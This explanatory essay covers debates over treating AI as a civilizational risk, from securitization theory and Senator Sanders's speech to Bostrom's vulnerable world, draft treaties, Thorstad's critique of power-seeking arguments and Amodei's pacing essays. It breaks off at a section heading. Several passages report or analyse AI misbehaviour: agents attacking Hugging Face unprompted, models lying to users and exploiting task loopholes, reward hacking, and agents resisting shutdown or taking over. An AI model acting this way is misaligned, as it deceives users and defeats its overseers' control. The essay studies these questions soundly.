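# Governing AI at the Scale of Civilization: The Case for the Framing, Its Critics and the Risk of Overreach

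## What it means to treat AI as a matter for civilization

Some politicians, researchers and company heads describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a problem on which humanity's survival or self-government depends. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the United States Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI is a "national emergency". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he warned of a threat to "the very future existence of the human race". His use of the phrase "national emergency" had no legal effect, because only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* (2026) quotes him asking for "bold action from Congress".

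The speech mixed several ways of talking about AI. Sanders spoke of lost jobs, privacy and the well-being of children. He said that a toy that killed children would cause an uproar and that a health department would shut a restaurant whose food made people sick, yet Congress lets companies build a product that might "wipe out all of humanity". Toys and restaurants belong to the ordinary law of unsafe products. Extinction does not, and the people who put it at the centre of AI policy usually hold four claims together:

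- AI endangers humanity as a whole, rather than a firm's customers or the citizens of one country.
- The loss could be irreversible. Extinction is the plainest case, but the term "existential risk" also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a form of rule that nobody can ever remove.
- No single state can prevent it, since a developer in any country could cause the harm everywhere.
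- Governments must act before they have proof, because the proof might be the catastrophe itself.

This way of presenting AI is the civilizational-scale framing. Its claims partly depend on one another. The case for acting without proof depends heavily on irreversibility, because when a harm is recoverable, a society can wait, count the injuries and correct its rules. The case does not require catastrophe to be likely. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders cited an estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton of a "10–20 percent" chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades, and that he granted his critics might be right but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". A person can also accept some of the framing's claims and reject others. Someone may think extinction is possible and still believe that one well-run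 country in the lead could prevent it.

Three other framings compete with the civilizational one. The first, product safety, concerns whether a particular system injures its users or people nearby, and the evidence builds up case by case. The second, rights and present harms, starts from people whom AI already affects through surveillance, racial bias or exploited labour. The third, national competitiveness, treats AI as a contest between states, in which a rule that slows domestic companies helps a rival. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes a United States executive order of January 2025 on the need to "retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". The competitive framing can sound as grave as the civilizational one, but the danger it describes is that one nation will lose its position to another.

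### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver set out the idea in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), which treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a bet or a promise does. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. The argument for this claim is that the threat must come first because every other question becomes irrelevant if the state does not survive.

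With Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, Wæver turned the idea into a full framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. It has four parts, which follow one another:

1. A speaker presents something as a threat to survival. Scholars call this a securitizing move.
2. The speaker names what is in danger, the referent object. Traditionally this is the state.
3. An audience accepts or rejects the claim.
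4. If the audience accepts it, the authorities can take exceptional measures, which would not have been possible in normal politics.

The Sanders speech has the first two parts. The speaker was a senator who said he was no expert and borrowed the authority of people who are, and the referent object was the human race. The measures he wants are in a bill that would permanently ban AI that far exceeds human abilities. He and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. He lacks the audience, so in the theory's terms he has made a securitizing move but has not yet securitized AI in the sense he wants.

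The audience is also the vaguest part of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, notes that the 1998 book gives no clear test for when an audience has accepted a threat, and that a single speech may have several audiences. The review separates moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote of the legislature. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion on the invasion of Iraq, but the consent of Parliament was enough. Sanders is closer to the opposite position. He cited a poll in which 81 percent of Americans said that Congress does too little to regulate AI, but Congress has given him no mandate. Even the poll is weaker support than it looks, since someone worried about jobs or data centres can want more regulation without believing that AI may end the species.

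### When humanity is the thing to protect

Wæver originally doubted that the concept of security could extend to humanity as a whole. In 1995 he wrote that the concept refers to the state, and he called "global security" an unclear term. States make good referent objects partly because each can point to another as the threat. Humanity has no obvious opponent and no parliament to persuade.

He and Buzan returned to the problem in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), which examines securitization above the level of states. They used the term macrosecuritization for cases where the thing to be protected is humanity or another very large group, and where many smaller security concerns are understood as parts of one overarching danger. The Cold War is the usual example, since governments saw local wars and coups across the world as episodes of a single struggle.

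Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the concept of securitization to AI. They tagged passages in twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press, using thirty codes, and counted which codes appeared and which appeared together. They also distinguished two kinds of security language. Threat language names a direct danger, often an adversary, and justifies exceptional measures. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precaution, safety margins and continuous management. Normal politics, where an issue is open to trade-offs against other goods, falls outside both.

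The two kinds of language appeared in documents from different parts of government. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32 percent of all the tags and "militarization" 1.60 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.34 and 10.67 percent, and the report referred to China 696 times. Most of the technical and scientific texts, by contrast, treated humanity as the thing to protect. Exceptions included Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which treats the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as the rival. The researchers chose the twenty-five texts, all from one country, so the sample cannot show how common each kind of language is, but it does show that people who agree on the gravity of AI may disagree about who is in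 danger.

That disagreement has practical consequences. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that attempts to protect humanity as a whole have failed mainly because great powers put their own security first. A government that sees AI chiefly as a weapon in a contest will spend more on the race and take less care, and in an extreme case might strike a rival's data centres before the rival pulls ahead. But national motives can also serve everyone. If a state protects its own citizens by making its developers limit what their models can do in biology, it lowers the risk of an engineered pandemic for its neighbours as well. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that whether a government aims to protect the nation or humanity matters less than how it describes the threat and which measures it picks.

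### Why the framing matters even if its claim is true

Securitization theory studies what follows when people accept that a threat is real, whether or not it is. *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction. The weapons did not exist, but the United States still went to war. People may also fail to recognize a real danger, or recognize it and take measures that make the danger worse.

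A framing therefore influences which institutions take charge and which proposals sound reasonable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that as American officials came to see AI as a national security risk, the Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, took a larger role. Biden's order required developers to report on the training of models above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have comparable duties, which can be defended without invoking human survival. Without that language, it would be much harder to pass compulsory registration and government control of every AI system above some level of capability, or the mass surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed as a way to stop people from building destructive technologies. Hobson and Corry (2023) raise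 this worry in the subtitle of *Existential security*, where they ask whether such language safeguards humanity or globalizes power.

None of this refutes the warnings. Showing that a speech is a securitizing move describes its form, and a warning about extinction would have the same form whether it was true or false. The language also does not determine what governments do with it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, asks why their rhetoric about AI has converged while their practices have not. It looks for the explanation in the habits of each administration, which securitization theory does little to explain.

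### From a one-sentence statement to the Senate floor

The language reached governments in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading scientists and company heads. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization. Their reading relies heavily on the comparison with nuclear war, since the statement proposes no measures. The lack of proposals probably helped it collect signatures, because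 both people who wanted a ban and people who were building the systems could sign.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament in her annual address in September 2023. The AI Act, which the Union was then negotiating, had a more ordinary design. It sorts systems mainly by use and places heavier duties on riskier uses. In November the British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "catastrophic" harm.

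The American government then moved away from this language. The executive order of January 2025 described AI as a race for leadership and regulation as a possible hindrance. The warnings continued outside the White House. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argued that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and quoted the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, on the "existential threat" of runaway AI development.

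In 2026 the warnings returned to American politics, some of them from company heads. Bernie Sanders's Senate office collected two from the start of the year. In January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and in February Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Both conditions reflect the claim that nobody can solve the problem alone. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) reports that Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, telling them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright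 ban on superintelligence when he announced his bill the next month, three months before the December speech.

### Three families of AI narrative

The civilizational framing is one of several stories people tell about where AI is going. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three families of these stories, using one manifesto to represent each. The first is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it. The second is by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms AI does to marginalized groups.

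| | Existential risk (MIRI, 2025) | Accelerationism (Andreessen, 2023) | Critical AI scholarship (DAIR, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless states halt or strictly control development | Abundance through growth | Technology that communities help to design and may refuse |
| Social order and values | Survival first; laboratories do not take the danger seriously | Markets and builders create progress; regulators obstruct it | Care, shared authority and redistribution |
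| Role of science and technology | A process that can escape human control | The answer to every material problem | A field of political struggle |
| Human agency | A narrow window for a global "off switch" | Entrepreneurs succeed if the state stays out of the way | Injustice repeats itself unless people resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the three all believe the future is fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy, and that this belief narrows the range of policies governments consider. They prefer rules that officials revise as they observe what AI does. The charge of determinism seems too strong. "This will happen unless we act" is a conditional forecast, and someone who thought the outcome settled would have no reason to write a manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that they have not traced how such ideas reach policymakers. Their comparison is most useful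 for showing what people disagree about, but it is coarse because it uses only one text per family. MIRI's position, for example, represents everyone who takes extinction seriously, including people who want to keep building AI.

People can be divided more finely into five groups by what they want governments to do about the framing. Supporters of worldwide restraint hold that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely and that states should jointly forbid it until somebody does. A second group accepts much of the danger but rejects a halt. It wants governments and companies to slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, or to keep it in the hands of a careful leader. Critics of emergency power fear that authorities given exceptional powers to save humanity will use them too widely and will not give them back. Critics of the AI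 industry argue that talk of extinction serves the companies that engage in it and draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Those who regard AI as a normal technology expect its effects to arrive gradually enough for ordinary laws and stronger defences to cope.

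## The case for worldwide restraint

The case for a worldwide ban on superintelligence starts from a general worry that a society could invent something it cannot survive. Supporters of a ban also argue that competing developers keep going even when they see the danger, because stopping alone gains them little.

### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Humanity cannot return a ball to the urn, because it cannot un-invent a technology.

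Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atom bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students forced out of the field would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would work out how to make the bomb themselves. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. Among millions of people, a few would want to destroy a city out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened.

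The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. That is well short of extinction. The default condition has three features:

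- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a serious crime virtually impossible.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

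| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes", the bomb made of glass and metal | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain from doing something devastating | "Safe first strike", where whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives | Global governance |
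| 2b | Very many actors gain from doing a little damage each | "Worse global warming", with a temperature rise of 15 or 20 degrees | Global governance, usually without close surveillance |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody intends | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | More caution before the first use |

In a note, Bostrom suggests that the race to build superintelligence could be a real case of type 2a. Competition could force the leading developer to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone who takes bigger risks. A developer that launches early imposes the risk on everyone else, and a catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting it.

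### Policing, governance and lasting safety

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world and thinks that two of them, restricting technology and changing people's motives, can do only a little. Stopping all technological development would do so much harm that he counts it as an existential catastrophe in its own right. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but this fails if the protective ones are much harder to invent. Changing people's motives is also unpromising, because if one person can end civilization, halving the number who want to do so leaves most of the risk in place.

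That leaves policing able to stop almost any individual and global governance able to bind almost any state. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", a deliberately Orwellian name. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. Software classifies what the wearer is doing. If it looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station reviews the recording and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of global GDP.

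He also acknowledges the dangers. Despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone else. People who know they are always being recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If a bad ideology or interest group captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way. Even a surveillance system kept on standby creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

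The paper's conclusion is weaker than its reputation suggests. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that it gives one reason for stronger policing and governance, but declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the others. He argues for starting early because a new vulnerability might leave states only months, or even days, to respond. States failed to put atomic energy under international control, and after decades of living with the known danger of nuclear war they have managed only limited disarmament.

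How AI should be governed depends on which type of vulnerability it presents. As long as a dangerous system takes thousands of specialized chips, only a few companies and states can build one, and an agreement between them could work without surveillance of individuals. Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could make conflicts between states worse. But if a dangerous system could one day be trained on a home computer, AI would become a type 1 problem, and the argument for watching individuals would apply.

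In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal of such measures "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping it low is the harder part, because even a constant risk adds up over time. At a risk of 10 percent per century, humanity has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten centuries, and at 1 percent it has about a 90 percent chance. Ord therefore thinks humanity needs lasting institutions that keep reducing the risk, as well as a way through any single dangerous invention. A halt to superintelligence would at best be a step towards this, because the halt could end.

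### Why each side builds

The race argument is easiest to understand as a game in which the United States and China each choose either to build superintelligence or to exercise restraint. The scores below are illustrative and run from 1, the worst outcome for a state, to 4, the best, with the American score first.

| | China restrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
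| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If China builds, the United States gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both states therefore build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

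The scores in the table already include the chance of catastrophe. To see its effect separately, suppose that whenever anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that both states get 0, and that otherwise the scores stay the same. Building alone is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*). At a 10 percent risk this is 3.6, still more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the race continues. Above 25 percent it is less than 3, and each state would rather hold back if the other does too. But against a rival that is building anyway, restraint is worth 1 × (1 − *p*) and building is worth 2 × (1 − *p*), so building is still the better choice at any risk below 100 percent.

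The 25 percent threshold comes from invented scores, and a bigger prize would raise it. In the real world too, what a treaty must do depends on how high leaders think the risk is. Leaders who think it is modest need a penalty that makes cheating unattractive, while those who think it is high mainly need proof that the other side has stopped. Hassabis and Amodei sounded like the second kind when they conditionally offered to slow down, though such a promise is easy to make while nobody else is stopping.

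Restraint is harder to sustain with more than two players. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe a form of the winner's curse in which, all else equal, the developer most likely to deploy a dangerous system is the one who most underestimates the danger. Developers' average level of caution therefore offers little protection if the least cautious one can deploy alone.

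### What a small chance of catastrophe is worth

A government that accepts all this still has to decide how much to give up for safety. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

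A 0.1 percent chance of losing the entire American population, about 331 million people at the 2020 census, amounts to an expected loss of 331,000 lives. Valued at $13 million each, those lives come to about $4.3 trillion, or $3.3 trillion at $10 million each. Nobody has measured the 0.1 percent, which only illustrates how large the expected loss can be even when the probability looks small. The total is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, so a measure that removes a tenth of it is worth at most a tenth as much.

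Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis to argue for more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so they multiply by 5/9 to estimate one person's risk of dying in one. After allowing for people who will die of other causes first, they put the average American's risk over the next decade at about 1 percent, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that many available measures would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even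 if future generations counted for nothing.

The estimate for AI makes up more than half of that total, and the authors call the AI figures the most speculative. They also mention that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly reworded questions.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone and compares its risk with that of Covid-19. During the pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. American agencies value a life at $10 million or more, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth at least $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head.

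In his model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on safety before a single moment of danger. At the best level of spending, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals how strongly the risk responds to spending, times the size of the risk, times the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. If those values are 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the ratio is 1.8 percent.

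In the baseline of Jones's full model, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The baseline places no value on future generations. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. When he drew the assumptions at random from wide ranges, the best level of spending averaged more than 8 percent and was at least 1 percent in most cases. Spending nothing was best mainly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

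The paper's baseline result, spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, looks too high under its own assumptions. That spending totals 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only part of the removable risk. In a worked example with the same assumptions, Jones values removing all of that risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. The March 2025 version appears to count the benefit in single years and the cost in ten-year periods. If so, its percentages considerably overstate the case for spending. The right amount depends mostly on how much each dollar reduces the risk, and nobody has good data on that.

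Neither work is an argument for a halt. Shulman and Thornley defend particular measures whose costs they can compare with the benefits, while Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead. In an earlier paper (2024), Jones asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth and found that fairly large risks can be acceptable if AI also reduces mortality. Supporters of a ban have to count the people who would die because it delayed a cure, so they need either a high probability of catastrophe or some reason to think that no milder measure would work.

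### A draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) claims both. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its draft treaty article by article. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it. They reject alternatives such as licensing or a joint international project because regulators do not know how to align advanced AI with human values either. A national ban like the one Sanders and Casar proposed would not meet their requirements, since other countries could carry on.

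The draft begins with the United States and China, which together form an Executive Council that decides by unanimity. Other countries join later. A technical body tracks chips, inspects facilities and updates the definitions. The limits depend on the number of basic arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Below 10²² operations, training needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must report their code, data and plans, and inspectors must approve and monitor the run.
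- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on the same scale. Scher and colleagues argue that the ceiling should be low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and a limit set too high could be fatal.

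Verification relies on hardware because chips are easier to find than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Under the draft, states would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones with the help of intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to check whether operators were running old models or training new ones.

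The most unusual part of the proposal by Scher and colleagues is a ban on some research. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that once took 16 chips would take less than one after three years, and the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 59,000 after ten. Without the ban, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which they call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. In Bostrom's terms, the ban is meant to keep AI from becoming a type 1 vulnerability. They think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and states could interview them. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the measure, but it would still be a serious intrusion because it would forbid people to work out and share certain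 ideas.

Enforcement starts with inquiries, which a state must answer within five days, and moves on to sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that is developing superintelligence. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stopped. A member may leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that time, the others can try to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

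These tools would probably work better against a small country than against the two founders, the United States and China. Neither founder could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, and each could veto the Council's decisions. Between these two, the agreement would depend mainly on each government fearing superintelligence and being able to see that the other had stopped. The draft seems fragile unless leaders put the risk above the threshold in the game.

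Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They propose stages that begin with transparency and voluntary commitments, and they expect that a crisis or public pressure could change minds quickly. They also concede that officials could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. But they argue that permanent authoritarian rule is a greater danger without an agreement, because one to ten people might then control a superintelligence. The halt might last decades. It would end once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and the world had strong controls against misuse.

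Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar case for a treaty. In 2023 he and Akash Wasil drafted one centered on a worldwide cap on the computation used in training. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he co-wrote, calls for measures to prevent superintelligence for twenty years so that states can build institutions and a science of safe AI. He and his co-authors argue that nobody can control a superintelligence today and that competing companies will not stop by themselves.

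### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

An obvious worry about the expected-loss argument is that it could justify almost any sacrifice, as long as someone can imagine a large enough disaster. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion then saves 10,000 lives in expectation, so a government could justify letting thousands of people die today for a reduction in risk that nobody could detect.

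Shulman and Thornley accept this criticism of arguments that rest on the huge number of people who might live in the future. They say that such arguments "overshoot", and that democratic governments cannot use them because most voters care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist. They instead count only people alive now. The same one-in-a-trillion reduction then saves 0.008 lives out of 8 billion, worth about $100,000 at $13 million per life. The loss from extinction is still enormous, but because it has an upper limit, a small enough probability no longer matters.

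This reply works against the extreme version of the objection, and the estimates in this debate are in any case around 1 or 10 percent, far from one in a trillion. The remaining problem is that these numbers rest on judgement. Because the threat has never occurred, an analyst can raise the estimate from 0.1 to 10 percent without contradicting any observation, and the expected loss grows a hundredfold. Restraint could also lead to improbable disasters, such as a war that begins with a strike on a data centre, and a fair calculation has to include them. The argument is much stronger for modest measures, which remain worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, than for a halt of several decades.

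### Is the evidence for power-seeking strong enough?

Those estimates depend heavily on whether advanced AI would try to take power from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments do not show that it would. These arguments start from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, power above all, are useful for almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to make money would both benefit from having more resources and staying switched on.

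Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help many agents reach their goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third, that many agents would pursue power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

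People who defend the third claim usually point to failures in training. Developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system learns to exploit it. In one experiment, an agent whose reward depended on seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, by then an old language model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

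He also examines a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, while other choices keep several states within reach. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour keeping options open as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that capable agents will tend to resist being switched off.

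Thorstad answers that we can learn little about the goals training actually produces by counting possible goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to attack her. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large "Dreamland" of connected but harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents should then choose to go there and never leave. Thorstad takes the implausibility of this result to show that the number of available states is a poor guide to behaviour.

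The criticism of the theorem is convincing within its limits. The experiment with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, since a model that gives the right answer in a conversation may still act differently during a long task. Scher and colleagues cite documented cases in which current models lied to users or exploited loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, so a model can evidently state a rule correctly and still break it. But lying about a task falls far short of disempowering humanity, and nobody has shown that the first leads to the second.

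Supporters of restraint can also reply that a flaw in an argument for danger does not prove safety, and that waiting for proof could be fatal. This is fair, but it is not enough, because the same reply could be used to excuse thin evidence for any imagined catastrophe. A better reply is that some dangers do not require an AI to seek power. A terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a virus, and a government could use one for repression. Scher and colleagues list such risks, but they think humanity could probably survive them, and they write that the main reason for their halt is the fear of misaligned AI taking over. Thorstad's objection therefore addresses their main argument.

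Doubt about power-seeking also makes a treaty harder to reach. In the race game, a leader who puts the risk at 5 percent values building alone at 3.8 and mutual restraint at 3. That leader would sign only under threat of penalties, and the United States and China are the two countries hardest to penalize.

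## The case for slowing or leading the frontier without stopping

Some people who fear advanced AI expect that a halt would not hold, so they think survival depends on who reaches the most dangerous systems first and how carefully they work. They disagree about what to do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants governments to slow frontier development. Others think the United States should concentrate on staying ahead, and some of them believe any slowing would help China.

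### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei's position shifted during 2026. In January, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* described stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, as untenable. He argued that competitors would carry on if one company stopped, and that authoritarian states would do so even if every company in the democracies stopped. He saw room only for a slight slowdown, in which the democracies could deny China advanced chips for a few years and use the time to build more carefully. In June, he asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

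By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face unprompted. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period ends between March and September 2027, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

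Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

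Supporters of a worldwide ban disagree with him mainly about whether those lessons will carry over to much more capable models. A year of careful study is very useful if such a model fails in the same ways as today's, only more seriously. But if it fails in new ways, the year may make people more confident without making the model safer. Scher and colleagues expect new kinds of failure, so they want a halt that could last decades.

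Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, gives three reasons for still rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company's careful practices spread because recruits and customers ask its rivals for the same. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field.

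Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how he would notice if it could not. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This is a good question because a treaty that everyone obeyed would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other reasons for continuing, which are the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety. If those two reasons are enough to justify continuing, better verification would not change his mind. In February he said he was in favour of trying to slow down if others did so, but he did not say whether he would support stopping.

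### A law with a speed limit

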